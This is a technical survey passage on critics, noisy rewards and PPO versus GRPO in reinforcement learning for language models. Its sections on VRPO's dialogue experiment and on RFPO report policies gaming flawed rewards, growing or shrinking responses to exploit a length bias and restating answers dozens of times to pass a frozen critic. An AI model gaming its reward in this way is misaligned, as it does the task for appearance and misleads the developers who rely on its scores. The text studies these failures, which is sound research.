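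GRPO has no critic, but if it only subtracts the group mean, random flips shrink its average update in the same way. Their main drawback is that training needs more responses. For a prefix with a value of 0.5, the reward is as variable as without flips but the signal is only 60% as large, so it takes about 2.8 times as many responses to estimate the signal equally well. For a value of 0.9, the flips also roughly double the variance of the reward, so it takes about 5.9 times as many.

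*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the flip probabilities and uses them to remove the bias. With a single known flip rate $p$, one such correction replaces each observed reward $\tilde R$ with $(\tilde R-p)/(1-2p)$, which equals the true reward on average. This restores the size of the signal but magnifies the noise by the same factor.

A critic could in principle identify some of the flipped rewards. Suppose $p=0.2$ and a finished answer has a 98% chance of being correct, judging by what the critic has learned. If the checker marks it wrong, the probability that the checker made a mistake is

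$$\frac{0.98\times0.2}{0.98\times0.2+0.02\times0.8}\approx0.92$$

If the answer had only a 50% chance of being correct, this probability would be 0.2, and the critic would add no information.

Ordinary PPO instead subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward, so the most surprising rewards produce the largest advantages in magnitude, and many of those rewards are wrong. In the example, the critic predicts 0.79, so the false 0 gives an advantage of −0.79, whereas a constant baseline of 0.5 would have given −0.5. EasyPPO weights prompts by return noise, but this can't distinguish a flipped reward from an unlucky one either.

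### A misread reward in the three-step example

The earlier example had a useful substitution, an algebra slip and a wrong answer. Suppose the checker now misreads the wrong answer as correct, while the critic's values are still exact:

| Step | λ = 1, correct reward | λ = 1, misread reward | λ = 0, correct reward | λ = 0, misread reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Useful substitution | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
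| 2. Algebra slip | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3. Wrong answer | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

The mistake adds $\lambda^{T-t}$ to the advantage of token $t$. At $\lambda=1$ it adds 1 to every advantage, so training reinforces the slip. At $\lambda=0$ it changes only the last token's advantage. With a low $\lambda$, the mistake barely changes the advantages of early tokens in a long response, but for the same reason a correct reward barely changes them either.

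The updates to those early tokens then depend on the critic, which was trained on the same checker's rewards. If the checker flips 20% of rewards at random, the critic's values after the first two steps are 0.65 and 0.35, and the $\lambda=0$ advantages become +0.15, −0.3 and +0.65. Training still makes the substitution more likely and the slip less likely.

The protection disappears if the checker makes the same mistake every time. Suppose it always accepts the wrong answer that the slip leads to. Every continuation after the slip then gets a reward of 1, whether or not the policy corrects the slip, so the critic learns a value of 1 there. The value before the slip is between 0.75 and 1, depending on how many of the other failures end in the same accepted answer. The slip's advantage at $\lambda=0$ is therefore between 0 and +0.25, when it should be −0.5.

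A bias toward long responses works the same way. If a reward model adds 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, the critic learns the true value plus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens it predicts the response will have. A phrase that makes the response 2,000 tokens longer without improving it gets an advantage of +0.2, and a more accurate critic only helps the policy find such phrases sooner.

According to *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, training a reward model and then deriving a value model from it is informationally equivalent to pretraining the value model directly. Training a critic only on a reward model's scores therefore provides no independent evidence that those scores are wrong. To remove a systematic error, a developer has to supply other information, such as correct labels or an assumption about what the error looks like.

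### VRPO

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) propose in *VRPO* that a better critic can compensate for noise in the reward. They observed that PPO spread advantages over unimportant words when rewards were noisy, and they changed the critic in two ways to prevent this.

One change is an information bottleneck. The critic compresses what it knows about a prefix into a random vector $z$, and a small network predicts the value from $z$ alone. The loss adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

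$$\big(V_\phi(z)-\text{target}\big)^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\phi(z\mid s_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of $z$ is from pure noise. This term penalizes the critic for every detail of the prefix that it keeps, so the critic should keep only details that help predict the reward.

The other change is a pair of auxiliary losses that keep the critic's representation close to ordinary language. A language model's frozen output layer turns this representation into next-token probabilities. One loss lowers the entropy of these probabilities at the tokens where it is highest, and the other raises the probability of the actual token where that probability is lowest. Each loss has a weight of 0.5 and applies to 80% of tokens.

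Zhu and colleagues tested VRPO with two kinds of unreliable reward. In the reasoning experiments, a model's own majority vote replaced the reference answer. They took 32 votes per problem when training directly on the test problems. When training on separate problems they took five votes, and kept the 31,209 problems out of 39,000 on which at least three agreed. In the dialogue experiment, the rewards came from a reward model trained on 36,000 labelled examples, and GPT-4o played the user in the evaluation. The scores are average percentages:

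| Reward | Policy | Tests | Before training | GRPO | PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on test problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Four in mathematics, three on facts and science | 22.32 | 24.37 | 23.80 | 25.84 |
| Votes on training problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Four in mathematics | 37.38 | 21.63 | 33.92 | 41.35 |
| Votes on training problems | Qwen3-8B | Four in mathematics | 58.40 | 59.26 | 58.40 | 60.55 |
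| Reward model | Qwen3-8B | Dialogue, end of training | 85.87 | 36.17 | 40.13 | 83.80 |

The noise level in the voting experiments depended entirely on how often the votes were wrong. It must have been high on some tests, since the starting model answered only 1.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The errors are also systematic, because when the vote is wrong, the label is the model's most common wrong answer, and every response that repeats it gets a reward.

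VRPO scored highest of the three training methods in every row, but in the two rows with the largest gaps, its lead came mainly from not getting worse during training. On Qwen2.5-7B with separate training problems, its whole gain over the starting model came from AIME 2024, where the trained model solved about five more of the 30 problems. Its scores on the other three tests stayed within 2.5 points of the starting model's.

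Training Qwen3-8B with VRPO raised its average score by about 2 points but lowered its AIME 2024 score from 41.67 to 33.33, slightly below the scores with PPO and GRPO.

In the dialogue experiment, the responses of models trained with PPO and GRPO grew much longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, and the models' performance collapsed. With VRPO, responses stayed the same length. But after 250 steps PPO and VRPO had almost the same score, 88.17 and 88.13, and VRPO then declined to slightly below its starting score. Stopping PPO early would have worked at least as well as training with VRPO to the end.

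### Correction or regularization?

These results don't show that VRPO's critic corrects wrong rewards. Its bottleneck keeps information that predicts the observed reward, including information that predicts the reward's systematic errors. Length takes very little information to represent, so the bottleneck's penalty should hardly discourage the critic from using it. The bottleneck is better suited to random errors because, like ordinary regularization, it makes individual wrong labels harder to memorize.

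Zhu and colleagues report that the critic's explained variance rose during training and its prediction error fell. Both measures compare the critic's predictions with targets built from the noisy rewards. If the critic had learned to correct systematic errors in those rewards, its predictions would differ from the targets, so a better fit isn't evidence that it did. Zhu and colleagues also show the advantages for one response, in which VRPO concentrated them on the important steps, but one response isn't enough to establish a pattern.

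Their ablations suggest that the gain depends heavily on the settings. The following averages cover the four mathematics tests in the experiment that trained on the test problems:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.31 |
| PPO | 39.52 |
| VRPO | 42.41 |
| VRPO without the bottleneck | 39.30 |
| VRPO with two bottleneck layers | 42.80 |
| VRPO with ordinary next-token prediction as the auxiliary loss | 39.51 |
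| VRPO with auxiliary losses on 20% of tokens | 38.56 |
| VRPO with auxiliary losses on all tokens | 41.15 |

Three of the variants did no better than PPO. The 80% token setting was the best of four on the same tests used to compare VRPO with PPO, which probably inflates VRPO's lead. Nearly nine-tenths of that lead comes from AIME and AMC, which together have only 70 problems.

The stable length in the dialogue experiment is harder to explain as a lucky choice of settings. A baseline can't remove a length bonus from the average update at $\lambda=1$. At a lower $\lambda$, a critic that fails to represent length could keep the bonus from affecting the updates to early tokens, though it might block useful signals too. If VRPO beat PPO by as much in a run with correct rewards, its advantage would have little to do with wrong rewards. Researchers could also score repeated continuations with both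 the faulty reward and a correct one, then compare the critic's predictions with the two average scores to find out which value it had learned.

### VIMPO

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, get a signal for each token without training a critic. They start from a known result about a policy that maximizes reward but pays a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. The best such policy raises the probability of a token more, relative to the reference model, the more reward the token leads to. The calculation also works in reverse, so the change in a token's probability indicates its advantage:

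$$\hat A_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the average of the log-ratio over all possible next tokens, so the advantages at each position average zero. The formula is exact only for the best policy. To move the actual policy towards it, VIMPO requires the advantages along a response to add up to the reward minus the group average:

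$$\mathcal L_V=\frac12\Big[\sum_t\hat A_t-(R-\bar R)\Big]^2$$

It then uses the same advantages in a PPO-style update.

To test this method on noisy rewards, Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the rewards at random while training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. By the formula for random flips, this halves every true difference in value. They evaluated the noisy runs after 200 steps and the clean runs after full training, always with correct scores:

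| Test | GRPO, clean | VIMPO, clean | GRPO, noisy | VIMPO, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.3 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.6 | 20.8 | 11.7 | 14.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.2 | 34.0 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| Average | 37.4 | 39.5 | 32.2 | 35.9 |

VIMPO's lead was 2.1 points with clean rewards and 3.7 with noisy ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that VIMPO is less sensitive to wrong labels because the reward does not directly enter its PPO-style update. But the reward does directly enter the other part of the method, the loss $\mathcal L_V$. The gradient of this loss pushes every token of a response in proportion to $(R-\bar R)-\sum_t\hat A_t$, so a flipped reward affects the whole response, much as in GRPO. The PPO-style part may still help, because its advantages depend on how all earlier rewards have changed the policy, and random flips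 partly cancel over many batches.

GRPO is particularly vulnerable to noisy rewards. When all eight responses to a prompt should get the same reward, GRPO normally gets no training signal from them. But with 25% of rewards flipped, about 90% of such groups contain both 0s and 1s, and GRPO updates the policy on differences that are pure noise.

The comparison doesn't separate robustness to noise from learning speed, since the clean and noisy scores come from different points in training and VIMPO may have learned faster in the first 200 steps. Kang and colleagues also ran each method only once, and they tuned VIMPO's two coefficients but none of the settings it shares with GRPO. They did not test PPO, so the experiment can't show whether a trained critic would have handled the flips as well.

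### A frozen critic as the only reward

If a critic predicts success well enough, it could replace the checker. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO, using about 563,000 scored responses. Then they froze the critic and continued training the policy with the critic's prediction at the last token as the reward. The critic also provided the baseline. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same problem, the critic ranked the correct one higher about 84% of the time.

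The critic had a length bias that its training rewards did not explain. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones got lower predictions, with a correlation of −0.43. This error would cancel in the average update if the critic were used as a baseline at $\lambda=1$, but the policy could exploit it when the critic's predictions were used as a reward. In an early run, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Accuracy fell by 17 points, while the average prediction went from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it.

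To counter the bias, Li, Li and colleagues grouped 512 responses by length and measured how the predictions varied with length, separately for correct and incorrect answers. They then subtracted this trend from the reward. The next table shows four runs that used the adjusted prediction directly. The strength of the correction is how much it varies among responses to the same problem, relative to the difference in prediction between correct and incorrect ones. The policy started at 21.2 on AIME 2026:

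| Strength of the correction | Change in response length | Best AIME score | Final AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The policy wrote shorter responses with no correction and longer ones with a strong correction. The best score, 29.2, was higher than the 25.0 that PPO reached with correct rewards, but it was the highest of many noisy evaluations. Li, Li and colleagues estimate 25.7 after adjusting for picking the highest. By the end of the run that produced the 29.2, 97% of responses reached the length limit, and the policy stated its answer 68 times per response instead of about twice.

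The fix was to turn the adjusted score into a pass-or-fail reward, 1 above a threshold of 0.52 and 0 below it, so that a response that already passes gains nothing from a higher prediction. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value and accuracy did not collapse. The length correction was also necessary, because with the threshold alone, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

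After 300 steps, RFPO averaged 41.1 on four tests and PPO with correct rewards averaged 41.8. The starting policy had scored 40.0, so PPO gained only 1.8 points. The difference between two of these averages has a standard error of up to about 1.2 from sampling alone. RFPO did no obvious harm, but the experiment left little room for either method to improve.

On the training problems, RFPO's true success rate rose from about 52% to between 53% and 54%, while the share of responses that passed the critic's test went from less than 1 point above the true rate to about 5 points above it. Only about a quarter of the increase in reward came from more correct answers. The critic still ranked responses as well as before, but more and more wrong answers passed the fixed threshold. When the checker scored a random half of the responses, the final gap between the pass rate and the true rate was only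 1.3 points.

At the start of training, RFPO's pass-or-fail reward disagreed with the checker on 6.6% of responses, compared with the 25% of rewards that Kang and colleagues flipped at random. But the policy can't learn to exploit random flips, whereas RFPO's errors depend on what the policy writes, so training can make them more common. The share of wrong rewards is therefore a poor measure of how much harm they will do.

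RFPO can also score unfinished responses. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off about half of the responses, RFPO averaged 47.6 during training and PPO averaged 46.6, in one run each. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost no responses finished, and only 21% of those that the critic would have passed were correct. Training with this limit lowered accuracy from 49.1 to 39.1.

Not updating the critic cut the time per step by 28%, saving 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps. The preparatory PPO training had taken about 940 GPU-hours, though it also produced the starting policy. RFPO therefore makes the most sense when correct scores are available for a while and then become scarce or expensive. The RFPO results don't show whether a critic can recover from bad scores, because the critic was trained on correct ones.

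### Making the reward model more consistent

Another approach is to improve the reward before the critic learns from it. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model, which reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. Such a model may pick differently when run again or when shown the answers in the opposite order.

ConsistRM uses the model's agreement with itself as the training signal. The model votes eight times on each pair of answers, with −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. The method adds the average vote to the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If five of the eight votes favour the first answer, the average vote is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25 and the second answer remains preferred. Votes that match the new label get a reward of 1, and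 the others get −1. A matching vote gets another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the rest.

On five benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on human labels. The gain depended on the earlier labels, since accuracy without them was 70.4%. Liang and colleagues also measured how often Qwen3-4B chose correctly in both orders. On two benchmarks, this share rose from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% after training on human labels.

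The method still uses some human labels, because Liang and colleagues needed them to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly every time. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict in every vote and in both orders, so ConsistRM would reinforce that preference. ConsistRM can reduce a reward model's random error and its dependence on order, but a critic trained on the resulting scores would still learn any bias that the votes share. Liang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the reward model itself, so we don't yet know how much a policy would gain from the more consistent scores.

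## Comparisons with training that uses no critic

The case against critics is mostly practical. According to *What Broke &amp; Why*, which collects lessons from practitioners, a critic roughly doubles the memory a run needs and can become unstable. When its predictions drift, so do the advantages computed from them. Developers who train on tasks with checkable answers usually sample many attempts per prompt anyway, so they can use the average reward of those attempts as a baseline without training a critic. This average contains no learned predictions, so it can't introduce bootstrapping bias.

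Sampling a group of responses to each prompt adds computation unless the developer would have sampled them anyway. With 128 responses per update, groups of eight cover 16 prompts, while a critic allows 128. Hou and colleagues add that a group has to wait for its slowest response. If completion times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, the slowest of eight responses takes 27 minutes on average, so a finished response waits 17 minutes on average. The policy changes during the wait, so the response no longer reflects the current version. Some settings, such as learning from live users, allow only one response per prompt.

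Most earlier comparisons used a single batch size, although a method that wins with 512 responses per update may lose with 4,000. VC-PPO and VAPO beat GRPO and DAPO in mathematics, and BPCO beat Dr. GRPO on some tasks and tied it on others. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. In these runs, PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective and differed mainly in how they computed advantages.

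### Alignment and noise

Let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\hat g$ the estimate from one response. Wei and colleagues describe an estimator by two numbers. Its alignment is the cosine of the angle between its average and the true gradient, and its noise scale is its variance relative to the squared length of its average:

$$c=\cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\,g\big),\qquad \nu=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}$$

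They consider only direction because common optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore a gradient's length.

Averaging $B$ independent responses divides the variance by $B$, so the batch gradient has an average squared length of $\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Its component along $g$ averages $c\,\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|$. Dividing this component by the typical length gives the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true one:

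$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B,g)]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

When $B$ is much smaller than $\nu$, noise dominates and the cosine is about $c\sqrt{B/\nu}$. As $B$ grows, the cosine approaches $c$ but never exceeds it.

If GRPO only subtracts the group mean, its alignment is exactly 1. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which shortens the average gradient by a factor of $1-1/G$ but doesn't turn it. Dividing by the standard deviation can lower the alignment. PPO loses alignment when it bootstraps from an inaccurate critic, but it usually has less noise. When PPO has both the lower alignment and the lower noise scale, the two cosines are equal at

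$$B^*=\frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k-1},\qquad k=\Big(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\Big)^2$$

If $B^*$ is positive, PPO has the better gradient at batch sizes below $B^*$ and GRPO has the better one above it. If $B^*$ is negative, GRPO has the better gradient at every batch size.

Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, and GRPO has $c=0.95$ and $\nu=4{,}000$. Then $k=(0.95/0.8)^2\approx1.41$ and $B^*=(4{,}000-1.41\times500)/0.41\approx8{,}000$. The table also includes a version of PPO that relies less on the critic, with $c=0.93$ and $\nu=1{,}500$:

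| Responses per update | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 8,000 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At small batch sizes, GRPO needs nearly six times as many responses as heavily bootstrapped PPO to get an equally good update direction. With lightly bootstrapped PPO, the batch size at which GRPO overtakes it shifts to about 56,000 responses. Beyond that point GRPO's lead can't exceed 0.02, which would look like a tie in practice.

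### Tests in simulated control

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. The policy swings a pole upright and balances it in Pendulum, and makes a two-legged figure run in HalfCheetah. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah.

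The measurements in HalfCheetah showed the expected trade-off between alignment and noise. From update 500 onwards, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, and it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic lowered alignment without reducing noise. With heavy bootstrapping, alignment also fell further as training continued.

Longer episodes should make GRPO noisier. An episode's gradient is its reward times a sum with one term per action, and these terms are uncorrelated, so the average squared length of the sum grows with the number of actions. Because the reward stays between 0 and 1, this growth gives an upper bound on the noise rather than a prediction. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 1,949 with 25, but only to 4,032 with 200.

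In Pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO grew with episode length, from 4 for episodes of 5 actions to 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions. At the largest batches, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at a batch of 65,536.

An earlier study favoured critics more strongly. In *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five control tasks, with ten runs per setting. PPO did much better on every task except CartPole, a short balancing task, where its score often reached the maximum and then fell.

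Much of this gap may come from the design of the comparison. Each GRPO group mixed episodes with different random starting positions, so the group average couldn't separate a good policy from a lucky start. Smaller groups generally did better than larger ones, which de Oliveira and colleagues attribute to this mixing. PPO also updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while GRPO updated only after whole episodes. In HalfCheetah, where an episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, one million steps of training gives PPO about 980 rounds of updates and GRPO 125. Wei and colleagues avoided both problems by starting each GRPO group from one state and matching the number of episodes per update.

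### Mathematics and terminal tasks

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems, with three runs per setting. For a longer task, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the result. They used length-adaptive GAE. At $\alpha=0.1$, the observed reward has an average weight of about 10% over a long response, compared with 43% at 0.5 and 73% at 1.5. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests or two terminal tests:

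| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
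| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO tied with the two PPO versions that used less bootstrapping and beat the heavily bootstrapped one. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by 2.9 to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all methods tied at 2,048.

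Every run in a task had the same number of updates, so a mathematics run with a batch of 4,096 used about a thousand times as many responses as one with a batch of 4. The table therefore doesn't show the best way to use a fixed number of responses. A developer with few responses per update could also run more updates or change the learning rate, which Wei and colleagues kept the same at every batch size.

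PPO's lead at a batch of 4 is also less impressive than it looks. Pretraining the critic took 3,200 responses, as many as the whole training run at that batch size. GRPO gained 3 points when its batch grew from 4 to 16, so doubling its responses might have added about 1.5 points, more than half of PPO's lead. At a batch of 16, pretraining increased the number of responses by only a quarter, so it matters much less. GRPO also had groups of only two responses at a batch of 4. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, half of such groups give no signal.

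The terminal results come from one training run per setting. Their standard errors, up to 0.9 points, reflect variation across eight evaluations of the same trained model, not variation between training runs. This matters for ranking the two PPO versions, because at a batch of 512, $\alpha=1.5$ led by 1.3 points on the tests but $\alpha=0.5$ led by 4.3 points on the validation tasks. PPO beat GRPO in all four comparisons at the smaller batches, but those comparisons rely on only two GRPO runs.

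### When a critic saves compute

A critic adds computation to each update, but it can reduce the number of responses needed. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and a batch of 128 scored slightly higher than GRPO with a batch of 512 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with 342 for GRPO. These figures exclude pretraining the critic, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared by all the PPO runs. Counting all of the pretraining toward this one run would bring PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, or about 40% of GRPO's.

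With a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO reached the highest average score with a batch size of 1,024, and larger batches used more compute without raising the score. A developer who can run batches this large has little reason to train a critic for similar tasks.

Whether a critic is worth training depends on the resources each response requires. Generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal tasks, and the estimates exclude the processors that ran the sandboxes. Paid tools or human graders would add to the cost of each response and favour the method that needs fewer responses. Wei and colleagues used critics as large as their policies, so the estimates don't show how much compute a smaller critic would save.

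### Baseline or token-level credit?

A critic can improve on a group average in two ways, as a less noisy baseline or through bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from each response when a critic credits individual steps, but some of their results suggest that the improvement comes from the baseline instead.

The control tasks also included PPO at $\lambda=1$, where the critic is only a baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was within 0.004 of the score for PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ at every batch size, so the light bootstrapping in the latter contributed almost nothing. At $\lambda=1$, PPO gives each token the same credit on average as GRPO without division by the standard deviation, so a critic can only make that credit less noisy.

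The critic's token-level predictions can still be useful. At $\lambda=1$ the baseline still changes from token to token, and an accurate one reduces noise more than a single number for the whole response. The test was also mild, since $\alpha=1.5$ already puts most of the weight on the observed reward. In mathematics, $\alpha=0.5$ beat $\alpha=1.5$ by 1.5 points at a batch of 4 and by 0.9 points at a batch of 16. Heavier bootstrapping may therefore help when responses are scarce, though both differences are a little under two standard errors. No language-model runs used $\lambda=1$.

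A second experiment in mathematics varied the critic's accuracy. Most of the critics were given the reference answer and a solution. At the last token, such a critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for a critic given neither. But the policies trained with these critics differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 on the test average. This result conflicts with the earlier trials, in which critics that were given the answer improved training. One explanation is that the two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response. The extra accuracy came late, when the policy had already made most of the choices that decided the answer.

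A critic that reads only the prompt would be a more direct test. If it did as well as an ordinary critic at the same batch size, the benefit would come from estimating how hard each problem is. If it did worse, predictions partway through the response would matter too.

### One response per prompt

Hou and colleagues designed Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization, or SAO, for agents whose attempts take very different amounts of time. Each attempt enters training as soon as it ends, and the policy updates while others are still running, so different versions of the policy may have written parts of the same attempt. SAO therefore ignores any token whose probability has changed too much. In the mathematics experiments, it keeps tokens whose ratio of new to old probability lies between 0.7 and 6.

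The critic updates twice for every policy update, and its attention layers stay frozen because they produced unstable gradients. GAE skips text that the tools return, since the policy didn't write it, and compares the value at the end of one action with the value at the start of the next.

The comparison with GRPO used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could run Python while solving mathematics problems. Each update used 128 responses, from 128 prompts for SAO and 16 for GRPO:

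| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 65.6 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | 67.7 |
| GRPO with SAO's token rule | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 79.6 |
| SAO with the token rule only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 80.9 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 83.6 |

The token rule made the largest difference. It raised GRPO's average by 12 points, mainly because ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Full SAO scored another 4 points higher. SAO with only the token rule, which presumably lacks the changes to critic training, beat GRPO with the same rule by just 1.3 points, so the critic helped much less without those changes.

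On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with the token rule scored 27.0%. With one attempt per problem, that gap is about as large as its sampling error. Hou and colleagues tested only batches of 128 and reported no repeated training runs. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a critic should have an advantage at this batch size but might lose it at a larger one.

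A model trained with a simpler baseline for single responses, the average of the eight most recent rewards for each prompt, scored 79.8 on AIME 2025, slightly below the starting model. The policy attempts each prompt only once per pass through the data, so most of those rewards came from much older versions of the policy. The critic could adjust to the current policy using rewards from every prompt.

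SAO also depends on pretraining its critic. *Li²SAO*, a paper from the Chinese company JD.com, reports that neither the pretrained critic nor the process that produced it is public, and tests SAO without the pretraining. It compares this approach with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B and testing it on three years of AIME problems. In mathematics without tools, GRPO led by 9.9 points at step 100 and by 1.7 at step 500. With a Python tool, GRPO led by 6.0 points at step 100, but the critic-based method finished 1.4 points ahead.

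When policy training began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 without tools and −5 with them, so its errors had four to six times the variance of the rewards. To correct this, the policy first trains on group-relative advantages while the critic learns to predict how far each response's reward lies above or below the group average. Once the critic is accurate enough, training switches to one response per prompt. This method matched or beat GRPO early on and finished with higher scores than the version with an untrained critic.

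### Values for whole turns

An agent's attempt has natural divisions, because the model acts and then the environment responds. A critic can estimate one value per turn instead of one per token. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The table gives average rewards:

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
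|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

When GRPO didn't collapse, it did about as well as token-level PPO, so the critic's main benefit was stability. In WebShop, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation or its penalty for moving away from the reference model didn't prevent the collapse, and using more prompts with fewer attempts each only delayed it. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy advantages and to giving every turn equal credit. They didn't test a different limit on policy updates, which had stopped similar collapses in other experiments.

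Turn-level PPO changes the update limit as well as the critic. It applies PPO's clipping to the probability of a whole turn, where small changes to many tokens compound. If each of 100 tokens becomes 0.2% more likely, the turn becomes 22% more likely and passes the usual limit of 20%. Many more updates hit the limit, so the gain over token-level PPO may come from smaller policy changes rather than better value estimates.

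Hou and colleagues found the opposite. After 400 steps, SAO with token-level values scored 89.8 on AIME 2025, compared with 87.3 and 85.8 for two versions with one value per turn. But by the paper's formulas, those versions took the turn's value from tokens the policy wrote during the turn. One used the last token, when the critic's input already includes almost everything the policy did in that turn. If the critic were exact, subtracting that value would remove nearly all of the credit the turn deserved. Turn-PPO uses the value just before the policy responds, which is a valid baseline, so the two results don't really conflict.

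*VETTA* (2026) uses one critic to estimate values for both turns and tokens. Each token's signal is the turn's advantage plus the token's own advantage relative to the rest of the turn. In principle, this lets the value of a whole turn guide the policy without giving every token in it equal credit.

### Critics in released models

Z.ai has made the clearest public commitment to critics. It trained GLM-5.2 with SAO, then used the same method on a larger and more varied set of tasks for GLM-5.3, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. SiliconANGLE also lists SAO among the technologies behind GLM-5.3.

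GLM-5.2's training included a second critic-based method, *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It lets an agent continue after filling its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The agent writes a summary, starts again from the summary and its latest turns, and receives one reward for the whole attempt. This splits the attempt into several pieces of training text, and a critic can estimate a value in each piece from the summary the agent has.

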